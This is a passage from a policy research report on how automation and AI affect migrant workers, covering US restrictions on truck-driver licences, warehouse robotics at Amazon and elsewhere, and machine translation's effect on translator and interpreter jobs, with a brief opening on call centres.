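The main cause is the federal restriction on non-domiciled commercial licences described earlier, which is unrelated to automation and could push out about 190,000 drivers. These licences are for heavy trucks and buses, and ordinary taxi and app drivers don't need them. Before the rule, asylum seekers with permission to work could get one (Abouhasira, 2026, *Roadblocks Ahead*), as could refugees and people who had arrived as children and were protected from deportation. Now they generally need to become permanent residents first.

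FMCSA first issued the rule as an interim rule in September 2025, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., suspended it that November. The agency published the final version, with minor changes, in February 2026. According to Public Citizen's *Petition for Review* (2026), Jorge Rivera Lujan and Aleksei Semenovskii challenged the final version together with two unions, the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees and the American Federation of Teachers.

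In May 2026 the same court refused to suspend the final rule while it considered the case. At a hearing on 15 September, its judges questioned whether the government had properly justified the rule on safety grounds or had relied too heavily on drivers' immigration status, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*. *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers* (Rahman, 2026) reports that in mid-November the challenge was still pending and the rule remained in force.

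A different court ruled in New York's favour on 13 November, but about the old regulations. New York had issued these licences for five years at first and eight years on renewal, even if the driver's immigration documents expired sooner. FMCSA found that 101 of a sample of 200 licences and permits outlasted the documents, and decided to withhold $73.5 million in highway funding from the state. The judges held that the regulations at the time had not required licences to expire with the documents, so the agency couldn't punish the state for it. They didn't rule on whether the new restrictions are lawful.

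The new FMCSA rule shuts out new arrivals at once but removes existing drivers gradually. National Law Review's *FMCSA New Rule Cracks Down on Non-Citizen Commercial Driver's Licenses* (2026) explains that drivers who already have a licence can generally keep driving until it expires. Someone in New York who renewed for eight years in 2025 could in principle continue until 2033. New licences last for a year or until the driver's permitted stay ends, whichever is sooner.

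Some drivers have lost their licences much faster. By May 2026, federal action against 26 states over licences that officials considered improper had led to more than 28,000 revocations. The Department of Homeland Security counted 1,233 arrests of commercial licence holders by immigration officers between 20 January 2025 and 28 October 2026. Even drivers with a valid licence may decide that a job with frequent roadside checks is too risky.

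The effects of the licence rule and automation could become harder to tell apart over time. If the rule makes drivers scarce and raises their wages, freight companies will have more reason to order driverless trucks, just as Danish firms were more likely to adopt robots where fewer migrants were available. Researchers could still separate the effects by comparing places and groups of drivers. The rule affects foreign nationals without permanent residence in every state, including New York, which had about 32,600 of these licences and permits in July 2025. Driverless trucks should first affect long-haul drivers on particular motorways, such as those in Texas, regardless of where the drivers were born.

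## Warehousing and parcel sorting

Automation is much further along in warehouses than on motorways, but it is uneven. Amazon has well over a million robots and roughly as many people in its operations worldwide, according to *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026). Most other companies have far fewer robots. *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti et al., 2025) covers warehouses at nine companies in Belgium, Poland and Britain, chosen to range from mostly manual to heavily automated. Only three used robots, and technology had replaced little labour overall.

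### From one truck to the next

The *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) describes how a traditional warehouse works. Goods arrive by truck, and workers put them on shelves. When an order comes in, a picker walks around the building, takes each item off its shelf and puts it in a container, which is then packed and shipped.

People still do most of the unloading. Zanoni and colleagues found that machines rarely load or unload trucks, because of technical and compatibility problems. Once the goods are inside, robots can lift boxes off pallets, and automated racks can store and fetch them.

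Machines have changed picking mainly by reducing how much workers walk. Four of the nine companies used "goods-to-person" systems, in which racks, conveyors or robots bring the goods to a worker who stays in one place. A worker in a British supermarket's warehouse said this had cut a day's walking from about 20,000 steps to between 1,000 and 2,000.

Machines can also fold, seal and label boxes, though a person often still fills them. Sorting parcels by destination suits machines because they can scan each label without identifying the contents. At an Amazon site in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots carry goods, sort parcels and move carts, according to Stenlund's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (2026). Workers often still do the last step by hand. WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* describes a Delaware warehouse where a robot takes a container of packages to the dock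 door and a worker loads the truck.

### Why picking is harder than moving shelves

A robot that moves shelves handles much the same object all day, on a flat floor the company designed for it. A picking robot has to recognise an item among others, find a place to grip it and use the right amount of force, and the next item may differ in shape, weight and firmness. In *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout* (Church), Amazon engineers describe robots that squeeze yoghurt pouches too hard, or knock down ten shampoo bottles while taking another from the shelf. Tennis balls are also difficult for robots to pick.

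Amazon's Vulcan robot has a sense of touch and can both pick items and stow them on shelves. *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the robot was working in only a couple of warehouses, on the top and bottom shelves of four-shelf units. People handled the other two shelves.

Companies don't always keep new robots in use. In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By February 2026 the company had stopped using it in its operations, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), though it plans to keep using the underlying technology.

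### Why warehouses hire so many newcomers

Software has made warehouse jobs easier to enter. It sends each worker one small task at a time through a scanner, screen or headset, which can give the instructions in different languages. Zanoni and colleagues conclude that this simplifies the work and increases the number of people who can do it.

Training is also short, and robots can make it shorter. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) studies a US online retailer, which it calls Sigma. An employee who developed Sigma's training materials said pickers could start working with robots after an hour of instruction, while older methods took several weeks to learn. Pickers who work with robots no longer need to learn where everything is.

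Many warehouses recruit through agencies, which can supply a large group of people before a busy season and withdraw them afterwards. This makes it easier for newcomers to get in, but also easier for the warehouse to drop them. In Britain, 37% of the warehouse workforce are foreign nationals, a count that leaves out migrants who have become citizens. In Belgium, 38% are of foreign origin, which can include people born there. The five operators below, from the same European study, show how much the workforce can vary within a country:

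| Warehouse operator | Automation | Agency workers | Migrants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifestyle retailer, Poland | High | 20% | 6% |
| Logistics company serving a home-improvement chain, Poland | None | 50% | at least 45% |
| Consumer-goods retailer, Poland | None | 80% | 80% |
| Pharmaceutical logistics company, Belgium | High | 40% | over 50% (by origin) |
| Chemical and pharmaceutical logistics company, Belgium | Limited | 20% | 70% (by origin) |

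The automated Polish warehouse has by far the smallest share of migrants of the three. Machines may have taken over the jobs migrants would have had. Alternatively, the other two companies may have seen little reason to buy machines while agencies could supply workers cheaply. That would fit the Danish finding that firms adopt fewer robots where more migrants live. Three warehouses are too few to tell which explanation is right, and they also handle different goods.

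Some large employers have pledged to hire refugees. In 2022 Amazon promised to hire at least 5,000 in the United States, less than half a percent of its current workforce there. Such pledges are targets for hires, so they don't show how many of the refugees would have found a job anyway or how long they stayed. A company can also keep its pledge while hiring fewer migrants overall.

### What happens to jobs when robots arrive

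The most useful evidence from inside a company comes from Sigma, which runs about 25 warehouses with 50 to 400 hourly workers each. Roughly a third use robots, a third conveyor belts and a third carts that workers pull by hand. Managers told Kowalski that they had not laid anyone off after bringing in robots, and personnel records confirmed this. The number of staff did not differ detectably between the three kinds of warehouse.

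This is reassuring for people who already work there, but it is weaker evidence about future hiring. With so few buildings, a moderate difference in staffing could go undetected. A warehouse with robots might also ship far more orders with the same staff, in which case Sigma would need to hire fewer people as its sales grew. To measure this, researchers would have to track orders, staff and new hires in the same warehouses before and after robots arrived, and compare them with similar warehouses without robots. Good studies of this kind seem to be missing.

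Employment across the industry has grown despite automation. The US warehouse workforce more than tripled in 20 years, to 1.8 million, as online shopping spread. Amazon had more than 200,000 mobile robots in its US warehouses in 2019, according to Fortune (2019), and its total number of robots has since grown at least fivefold. Its US workforce grew too, more than tripling between 2018 and 2025 to almost 1.2 million, according to a New York Times article reproduced in Picciano's *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*.

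However, Amazon now has fewer workers per building. Del Rey cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that put the average at its lowest in 16 years. The average fell partly because Amazon opened more small delivery sites, which never needed many people.

### Amazon's internal plans

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid more than 160,000 US hires by 2027. Particle.news' *Leaked Documents Outline Amazon Push to Automate 75% of Operations* adds that Amazon expected its sales to double by 2033 and aimed to handle them without more US staff, avoiding some 600,000 hires. A warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, already needed about 25% fewer workers, and Amazon planned to copy its design at about 40 sites.

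Amazon replied that the documents reflected the view of one team. Its chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, had earlier told Del Rey that a warehouse with 1,000 workers today might have "a thousand or more" in the future, because robots would bring in more orders and people would still have to handle errors and repairs. But he would not guarantee to Church that all jobs would remain.

A year later, Amazon planned to hire over 300,000 people in the United States for the 2026 holiday season, 20% more than the year before (The Straits Times, *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season*, 2026). This was its first increase in holiday hiring in three years (Compton, *Amazon to hire more than 300,000 US workers for holiday shopping rush*, 2026). Forecasters expected seasonal hiring at logistics and warehouse companies overall to be about flat.

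Holiday hiring is a poor test of the plan, though. Many of these jobs last only a few weeks, and Amazon can need extra people in December even if it needs fewer for the rest of the year. The 160,000 is how many more people Amazon would have hired without the robots, which no one can observe. The company could hire more people than last year and still hire far fewer than it would have without them.

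### Jobs that are never created

Layoffs and avoided hires can reduce employment by the same amount, but they affect different people. A laid-off worker may receive notice, severance pay or help from a union. When a company avoids hiring, someone who would have applied later doesn't find a job.

Warehouses can shrink without layoffs because so many workers leave. A hypothetical warehouse with 1,000 workers, half of whom leave each year, normally hires 500 people a year. Robots then reduce the staff it needs by 25%, the same proportion as in Shreveport. In the first year, the warehouse hires 250 people, half the usual number, and ends with 750 workers without laying anyone off. If half of these workers leave each year, it hires 375 people a year from then on.

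The people who miss out on those 250 jobs may include school leavers and workers from other industries. Newcomers are likely to be among them, because they depend heavily on jobs with few requirements. Some newcomers will not yet have entered the country when the company decides to buy the robots. They don't appear in its layoff figures, and if they later struggle to find work, no one will connect it with that decision. Migrants who already have a warehouse job may lose nothing, or even benefit if the company keeps them on to work with the machines.

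However, some of the jobs that robots fill would otherwise have stayed vacant, so automating them takes no work from newcomers. Some Amazon teams once warned that the company could run out of people to hire, partly because its warehouse workers quit or got fired so quickly. European warehouses also struggle to fill vacancies, which is one reason they automate. But employers may also call it a shortage when people refuse the pay and conditions on offer, which employers might have had to improve without robots.

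### Working at the machine's pace

For those who do get a job, robots take away much of the walking and heavy lifting, but also some of the worker's control. In the Belgian pharmaceutical warehouse, bins arrive at the workstation one after another, and a screen shows how many items to take from each. The worker has to keep up with the system's pace. Scanners also record what people do. A worker in a British warehouse said that some managers ask for an explanation if a scanner has been idle for 15 or 20 minutes.

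Kowalski surveyed 1,506 hourly workers in 16 of Sigma's warehouses. People in robot warehouses reported less say over their work, less variety and less support from supervisors and co-workers than those in warehouses with hand-pulled carts. They also worried more about losing their jobs and were more inclined to quit. Conditions were about as poor in warehouses with conveyor belts, an older technology. Among people who worked directly with robots, those who stood at a workstation while robots brought them shelves were worse off than those who moved around with a robot.

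The weaker support could matter more for migrants, who often have few other references or contacts. But Kowalski's analysis doesn't separate workers by birthplace, so it can't show whether migrants lose more of this support than others or depend on it more. The survey also left out agency and other temporary staff, and Sigma's workers answered it only in English or Spanish.

Managers can influence how much the work deteriorates. *Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens* (Krzywdzinski, 2026), a review of 77 studies of automation, found that logistics tasks became simpler in five studies and more complex in two. One study it discusses, of eight warehouses with robots, found that work became simpler and more intense where managers cared only about efficiency, while workers mostly gained skills where managers also wanted better jobs.

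### Fewer serious injuries, more minor ones

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024), in *Lucy and the chocolate factory*, linked warehouse robots to 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, keep people off work. Non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often lead to lighter duties instead (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025). The three researchers attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace of work.

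Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on how common severe and non-severe injuries were before. A warehouse with 100 of each would go to 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 200 to 237. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been nearly twice as common as non-severe ones.

Amazon reports that its rate of recordable injuries and other incidents fell by 43% in six years. That decline could have many causes, while the study tried to isolate the effect of robots, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Neither shows how injuries differ between migrants and other workers. A strained wrist could be a bigger problem for a newcomer, whose other job options are often manual too.

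### The step from picker to technician

Robots create some better-paid jobs in monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. Amazon says that its robotics apprenticeship pays up to 40% more per hour than entry-level work. It offers temporary holiday staff an average of $20 an hour, and 40% more than that would be $28.

There are far fewer engineering jobs than picking jobs. A British supermarket chain in the European study had at most 60 engineers at its most automated site and over 12,000 employees across its distribution network. Picking also does not prepare people well for engineering jobs, because an hour's instruction at a workstation teaches very little about motors, sensors or software. Zanoni and colleagues found that many warehouse workers, especially those on temporary contracts, had negligible training and career opportunities.

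Little is known about how often migrants who start on the warehouse floor become technicians or even team leaders. The Swedish registers described earlier suggest that most people who start in low-skilled work stay there, but the data don't separate warehouse workers from others. Newcomers who worked as electricians or mechanics before migrating may be best placed to move up, if employers accept their foreign certificates and they can read the local language well enough to follow a safety manual.

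## Translation: less work for bilinguals, lower language barriers for others

Machine translation of text and speech can lower the language barrier, one of the main barriers that lead newcomers to warehouse work. Warehouse robots do not lower any of these barriers. With a phone, a cleaner who speaks no Swedish can read a Swedish job advertisement. But the phone also does small translation jobs for which a bilingual neighbour or a translation agency used to charge.

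### From translating to correcting

Translation agencies used to pay freelancers by the word, or by the minute of video for subtitles. Many now have a program translate the text first and pay a freelancer to correct the result, which the trade calls post-editing. They pay less for this because they expect it to be quicker. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, says one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator, who works on legal and financial texts, says agencies in her field cut the rate per word by about half.

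Checking a machine translation properly is slow, because the translator has to read it alongside the original. Many experienced translators refuse to do this work, and people with less skill are taking their place. This may not give newcomers much of a way in, because the pay is poor and more companies are now using machine translations without paying anyone to check them.

Companies in China complete nearly 30% of translation tasks entirely by machine and about 40% by post-editing machine output, according to the head of a Beijing translation school cited in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?") (樊, 2026).

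Beginners seem to have lost the most from machine translation. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), includes interviews with four translators. They said beginners used to get their first experience from cheap, simple orders, but machines now do much of that work, and clients for the rest want translators with years of experience. All four are Chinese and work in China, so their accounts don't show what happens to migrants. But a migrant hoping to start with small agency jobs would face the same problem, probably with fewer contacts to help get round it.

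### What happened to jobs and pay

Michigan Public (2024) reported that the number of American jobs for translators and interpreters (who work with speech instead of text) grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, even though free machine translation was available. Machine translation may still have slowed that growth if globalisation and migration were raising demand at the same time.

In 2025, Llanos-Paredes and Frey published an attempt to measure the shortfall. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation tool as an app. Where people used Google Translate more, translator employment did worse. This comparison alone could mislead, because places with many migrants may have both more app users and more demand for interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people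 use the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs, and ran placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where the app should have had no effect.

Frey estimates in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* that machine translation led to about 28,000 fewer translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. The official count for 2023 was 78,300 jobs, according to the language-industry news site Slator. If the two figures are comparable, there were about a quarter fewer jobs than there would have been without machine translation.

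That estimate could be too low. If a company in Ohio starts using translation software, it may stop sending work to a translator in Texas, and a comparison of local markets would not link the translator's lost work to the software. Most of the period studied was also before ChatGPT.

The US had 73,900 interpreting and translating jobs in 2025, nearly 6% fewer than in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. Translators' share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak, according to the Financial Times. The Bureau nevertheless predicts 2% growth by 2035, partly because it believes computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. There is reason to doubt this forecast, because an earlier official one, which Slator reported, was for 80,300 jobs by 2026.

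Pay for interpreters and translators has slipped relative to other work. In 2016, the median interpreter or translator earned about 25% more than the median American worker ($46,120 against $37,040). By 2025 the difference was 18% ($60,170 against $50,980). The Financial Times says that translators' typical wages are now below the average for the whole economy. Both claims can be true, since a few very high earners pull the economy-wide average well above the median.

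The official pay figures leave out the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators* gives a much lower average salary, $47,046 in 2024, probably because its figures cover more part-time and freelance workers. Newcomers who take occasional jobs are more likely to resemble these workers than salaried hospital staff.

### Freelance work online

Online marketplaces, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them, record each transaction. *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* uses such records to compare two launches: Google's neural machine translation, a big improvement on older systems, in data from 2016 and 2017, and ChatGPT in data from 2022 and 2023. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how demand changed over the same period for work that the tool affected more and work that it affected less. It separates ordinary translation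 from "transcreation", in which a translator rewrites a text, such as an advertisement, to suit another culture.

Google's system reduced demand for ordinary translation but had no detectable effect on transcreation (creative translation). ChatGPT reduced demand for both, and by substantially more. A translator who responded to Google's system by specialising in creative work would have been safe for about six years, until ChatGPT arrived.

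The number of new translation projects on the main marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to Oxford data cited by the Financial Times, though other causes may have contributed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that translators on these platforms earned less although prices hardly changed, so they must mainly have lost work. At the agencies described above, rates fell too. This may be because agencies now pay translators to correct machine translations, while marketplace clients who are satisfied with a machine translation don't post the job.

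Qiao (2024) proposes a model of why AI helps some freelancers and replaces others. In the model, AI makes workers in an occupation more productive, and they can gain from doing more work, until it passes an inflection point where clients can use it without them. ChatGPT increased the work and earnings of freelance web developers, but it appears to have already passed this point in translation. If the model is right, web developers' gains may be temporary.

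Many freelancers on these marketplaces never left their home country, so the studies are not about migrants. The loss of online translation work still matters to newcomers, because it was one of the few skilled jobs people could do without a local employer, references or a recognised degree.

### Interpreting in hospitals, courts and schools

Community interpreters help people talk to doctors, judges, teachers and officials. This work appears to have held up better than written translation, but the evidence is mixed. The Bureau counts interpreters and translators together, so the best guide is where they work. Multiplying the published shares by the total number of jobs gives these approximate figures:

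| Setting | Jobs in 2023 | Jobs in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-employed | 25,100 | 20,700 |
| Professional services, including language agencies | 20,400 | 22,200 |
| Schools and other education | 14,100 | 11,100 |
| Hospitals | 4,700 | 5,200 |
| Government | 3,900 | 3,700 |
| Other | 10,200 | 11,100 |

Jobs in hospitals and government combined stayed about level while self-employed work fell by 17%, as we would expect if people still want a human where mistakes are dangerous. The small rise in hospital jobs may only reflect rounding. Schools don't fit this pattern, since they lost about a fifth of their posts. Many school interpreters use sign language, and tight budgets may explain the loss better than software does.

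Some employers can't find enough interpreters. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. Austin (2026), in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*, attributes the shortage to low pay, stress and the psychological toll of the work. A shortage caused by low pay also gives the court a reason to try software, so it doesn't mean that interpreters' jobs are secure.

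The main reason to keep human interpreters is that machine translation makes errors. A patient and a doctor who share no language can't tell when a program has mistranslated a dose, because each understands only one side of the conversation. A human interpreter can notice confusion and ask what the patient meant. Vieira (2024) warns that people in health care and policing already use machine translation, with little public discussion or evidence of how much they rely on it.

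Some public services are becoming more willing to take the risk of using AI translation. In July, Murphy (2026) reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI to reduce this cost. In December, Emerson (2026) argued in *Lost in translation*, an Irish Times column, that AI translation could succeed in most places if it could work in an emergency department. The column is opinion rather than a trial, but it challenges the idea that high stakes will always protect interpreters' jobs.

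Interpreters' working conditions can also get worse even if they keep their jobs. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports staff accounts of a scheduling program introduced in 2025 at LanguageLine, an American company that interprets by phone. Sara Ramirez, a Spanish interpreter, used to have a few minutes between calls but now gets as little as 15 seconds in busy hours. A union that is trying to organise the staff surveyed 161 of them, and a majority reported high levels of burnout. The program fits more calls into each shift without translating anything, so the company may need fewer interpreters for the same number of calls.

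### When the law requires a qualified human

Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, US health care providers that receive federal funds must offer a free, qualified interpreter when a patient needs one, and can't make patients bring their own. They may use machine translation for written text, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024), a qualified human translator must review it when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical.

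Many medical documents meet at least one of these conditions, according to Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services*. However, the health department chose not to require human review of every machine translation. A hospital would need a translator to check a surgical consent form, but perhaps not a parking notice.

When the department proposed the review requirement, it wrote that all the studies it had examined found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Those studies tested older systems, so the rule could remain in force after the evidence for it is out of date. Hospitals that find current tools far more accurate may press for a change.

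A federal court struck down parts of the same regulations in October 2025. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) explains that those parts concerned gender identity, so the language rules are still in force. Courts have separate rules, and most US states require court interpreters to be certified. Language access at federal agencies is less secure, and three senators introduced a bill to protect it in July 2026, according to Maui Now's *Hirono co-sponsors bill to protect federal language access services* (2026).

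These rules protect some interpreters' jobs, but few of those jobs are open to newcomers. The American Translators Association's *Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and Language Access* defines a qualified interpreter as someone who knows specialised vocabulary, interprets accurately and impartially, and follows a code of ethics. A bilingual hospital cleaner whom nurses used to ask for help would rarely qualify. The law therefore preserves work for trained professionals, while software takes over the easy written work and much of the occasional work that an untrained migrant might have started with.

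### Bilingual work under other job titles

Most people who earn something from a second language do so in jobs other than translation. A clinic may hire a receptionist partly because she speaks Spanish, or a wholesaler may hire a clerk who can phone suppliers in China. Language skills can give migrants an advantage over native-born applicants with better references.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey also studied this kind of demand, and found that it fell where people used machine translation more. The decline covered all five languages they examined: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Frey writes that it was less severe in information technology and engineering. The losses here could exceed those among translators, because far more people work as receptionists and clerks. But an employer who stops asking for Spanish may still hire a Spanish speaker, so a fall in advertisements is not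 an equal fall in jobs for migrants. (Call centres, which also hire for language, are the subject of the next section.)

Migrants do a good deal of unpaid interpreting, and software can lighten that work. *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI* (Liebling, Lahav and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with Hindi speakers who had moved to Chennai, where most people speak Tamil. They had moved within India, unlike the migrants discussed elsewhere in this report. The interviewees relied on friends, strangers and their own children to interpret. One relied on their boss, which could make it hard to complain about the job.

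### What speaking the language is worth

Knowing how much migrants gain from learning the language themselves is useful for judging how much translation tools could help. *English Proficiency and Labor Market Outcomes in New England* (Jackson, 2026) uses survey data from 2000 to 2023 on about 1.3 million immigrants across the United States, who rated their English on a four-step scale: not at all, not well, well and very well.

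Immigrants who speak good English may also be more able or ambitious, so comparing them directly with other immigrants could mislead. Jackson used the fact that young children learn languages more easily. Someone who came from Portugal at age 5 will usually speak better English than someone who came at 15. The later arrival could also earn less for other reasons, such as having to change schools as a teenager. Jackson therefore compared the earnings gap between early and late arrivals with the same gap among immigrants from English-speaking countries such as Jamaica, whose English depends little on their age at arrival. The difference between the two gaps should be the effect of English.

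On this estimate, moving up one step raises annual earnings by 59%, so someone on $30,000 would earn about $47,700. Adjusting for schooling, industry and occupation reduces the increase to 24%, or about $7,200 for the same person. More than half of the benefit therefore seems to come from staying in education longer and getting into better-paying kinds of work.

Everyone in this part of the study arrived before the age of 18 and had been in the United States for at least 16 years. A warehouse worker who improves her English at evening classes at 35 won't also gain extra years of American school, so the 59% is almost certainly too high for her. Even the 24% may not apply to her, because it comes from people who grew up partly in the United States.

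The benefit also depends on the job. In *Language Skill Complementarity*, Berman, Lang and Siniver surveyed Soviet immigrants in Israel about their pay and Hebrew, both when they started their current job and later. For programmers and computer technicians, pay rose by about three percentage points more with each year in the job than it did for native-born colleagues, and better Hebrew explained two thirds to three quarters of the difference. Construction workers and petrol station attendants did not catch up with native-born workers at all. Furtado and Kong (2019) add that factory workers may need hardly any English, especially if their colleagues speak their language, but struggle to move to another sector without it.

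### Whether a translation tool can open the same doors

A translation tool could give newcomers some of these benefits without years of study. The clearest evidence that software can substitute for a language skill comes from well-paid work. In *Breaking the Language Barriers?*, Fang and Lin studied what happened as Google Translate added languages at different dates. After each addition, American financial analysts made more accurate forecasts for companies that did a lot of business in countries where the language was spoken. Analysts with limited language skills improved most. However, the analysts were reading foreign documents for jobs they already had, while newcomers have to persuade someone to hire them and then talk to colleagues all day.

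In low-paid work, translation tools mostly help people do the jobs they already have. *When Technologies Are Not Enough* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Gonzalez-Bejar and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 house cleaners in the United States. Translation apps helped them talk to clients and negotiate pay, which is valuable for people who work alone in someone else's home, but the researchers concluded that technology had not transformed their working conditions. Warehouse scanners that give instructions in several languages also help existing workers, although they can also help people get hired who could not have followed spoken orders.

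The immigrants Liebling and colleagues interviewed in Seattle often used translation apps but found them useful only for short exchanges. The apms made significant errors, handled dialects poorly and lacked trade-specific vocabulary. The interviews predate large language models, and today's tools handle long conversations and technical terms far better. But a delay of a few seconds per sentence still matters in a busy kitchen, and it matters more when someone shouts a warning on a building site.

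Judging by the Swedish experiment by Carlsson and colleagues, if a chatbot had made the application letters in the weakest Swedish as good as the best, the applicants would have received about seven more interview invitations per 100 applications. But now that anyone can send a faultless letter, employers may test applicants by phone instead. Applicants who speak Swedish less well than their letters suggest might then be worse off than before, because they would have spent time on an interview that could not lead to a job.

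A better test would be to give a good translation tool to randomly chosen newcomers and follow their jobs and pay for several years. It would also help to know whether employers who adopt translation tools stop asking for the local language. Llanos-Paredes and Frey measured demand for foreign languages, so their study can't show whether these tools make it easier for a Spanish speaker with little English to get hired.

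Translation tools help only people who can use them well. *Empowering Migrant Communities through Machine Translation Literacy* (Phanthaphoommee, Pidchamook and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that developed a course to teach migrant workers how to use Google Translate on their own.

### Whether tools discourage people from learning

The more a newcomer can earn with a translation app, the less she gains by learning the language. In a hypothetical example, a year-long part-time language course costs her $9,000 in lost wages. Without the app, she would earn $28,000 a year if she didn't learn the language and $34,000 if she did, so the course would pay for itself in 18 months. With the app, she can earn $31,000 without learning the language, so the course takes three years to pay for itself, and she may not take it if she isn't sure of staying that long. She is better off at first, but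 could miss later promotions that depend on speaking to people directly.

The best evidence for this effect comes from research on delivery jobs rather than translation tools. In the Austrian study, unemployed refugees in cities with these jobs, which require little German, were less likely to take language classes or other training. A translation tool that made many other jobs possible without German could have the same effect on more people.

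Many migrants don't learn the local language even when they have no good translation tool. Some migrants interviewed in Chennai had lived there for years but knew very little Tamil. They considered their stay temporary, and those who had tried to learn said they lacked the time. A translation app wouldn't reduce language learning among people who were never going to study, and it may help them get proper treatment at a hospital.

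Translation tools can also make learning a language easier. Jedwab, Cukier and Donaldson (2026), in *Language Skills & Translation Tools for Adults*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,000 people in Quebec. Of these, 80% believed that machine translation had improved their second language, though the survey didn't measure whether it had. Among immigrants, 79% of those with good English used translation devices, compared with 56% of those with very good English. People may stop using the tools as their English improves, or those who use them may improve less.

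The risk that translation apps will discourage language learning is probably greatest for people in jobs like those of the Israeli construction workers and petrol station attendants. Their pay doesn't rise with their language skills, so they learn mainly to get a different kind of job and to manage life outside work. If they can use an app to communicate with the landlord and the school, the main reason left is the prospect of a different job, which is distant and uncertain. People who already have skilled jobs have much stronger reasons to keep learning, because they talk with colleagues every day and could earn more.

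### How many newcomers would have to gain

One way to compare the two effects is to calculate how many newcomers would have to get better jobs to make up for each interpreter's job lost. This number is the interpreter's loss of income divided by the average newcomer's gain. In an invented example, an interpreter earning $60,000 a year loses her job and either finds office work at $40,000 or stays unemployed on benefits of $12,000. A translation tool helps newcomers move either from cleaning at $28,000 to a stockroom job at $32,000, or from the same $12,000 benefits into cleaning.

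| | Interpreter finds office work (loses $20,000) | Interpreter stays unemployed (loses $48,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers move from cleaning to a stockroom (gain $4,000 each) | 5 newcomers | 12 newcomers |
| Newcomers move from benefits to cleaning (gain $16,000 each) | 1.25 newcomers | 3 newcomers |

Far more people have to use the tool than benefit in this way. If it helps one user in 50 get a stockroom job, five such jobs require 250 users. If half of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other newcomers in the same position, a net gain of five jobs for newcomers requires 500 users.

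Even so, the total gain could exceed the loss, because there are far more people with language difficulties than interpreters. If it takes five newcomers' gains to make up for each of Frey's 28,000 missing jobs, 140,000 people would need to benefit. Jackson reports that 44% of foreign-born people aged 16 and over in the United States speak English less than very well. That is around 20 million people, of whom 140,000 would be under 1%. Some of the missing jobs would also have gone to people who aren't migrants. Translation tools quite plausibly help migrants as a group, but nobody seems to have measured how many have got a better job because of one.

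Translation tools would rarely help the people whose work they replace. Interpreters already speak the local language, so the tools remove no barrier for them. In the United States, interpreters and translators are 44 years old on average, 72% are women, and most need a degree to enter the occupation. The tools would mainly help recent arrivals who don't speak the language well and could not have become interpreters. A refugee who is fluent in two languages but has nothing else that employers recognise may lose the best first job open to her, even if her neighbours find work more easily.

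Gains and losses will also depend on people's language. The head of the Beijing translation school points out that AI is weaker in languages with little written material to learn from. Spanish speakers can expect good tools but fewer paid translation jobs. Bilingual Tigrinya speakers may keep getting interpreting work for longer, while others wait longer for an app they can rely on in a job interview.

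## Call centres and customer service

Call centres also pay migrants for a language they speak, but the work takes far less training than professional interpreting, and an agent can do it in a single language. AI can suggest answers to agents who are still learning the job, but it can also handle the easiest queries by itself, and new agents usually learn on those queries.

### Simple queries, account problems and complaints

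Many companies divide customer service into tiers by difficulty. In the simplest queries, customers ask for a fact or a routine action, such as a delivery date or a password reset. Account problems, such as a disputed bill or a missing payment, require an agent to search the records and work out what went wrong. Complaints often come from people who have already tried to get help, so the agent has to calm them down as well as solve the problem.

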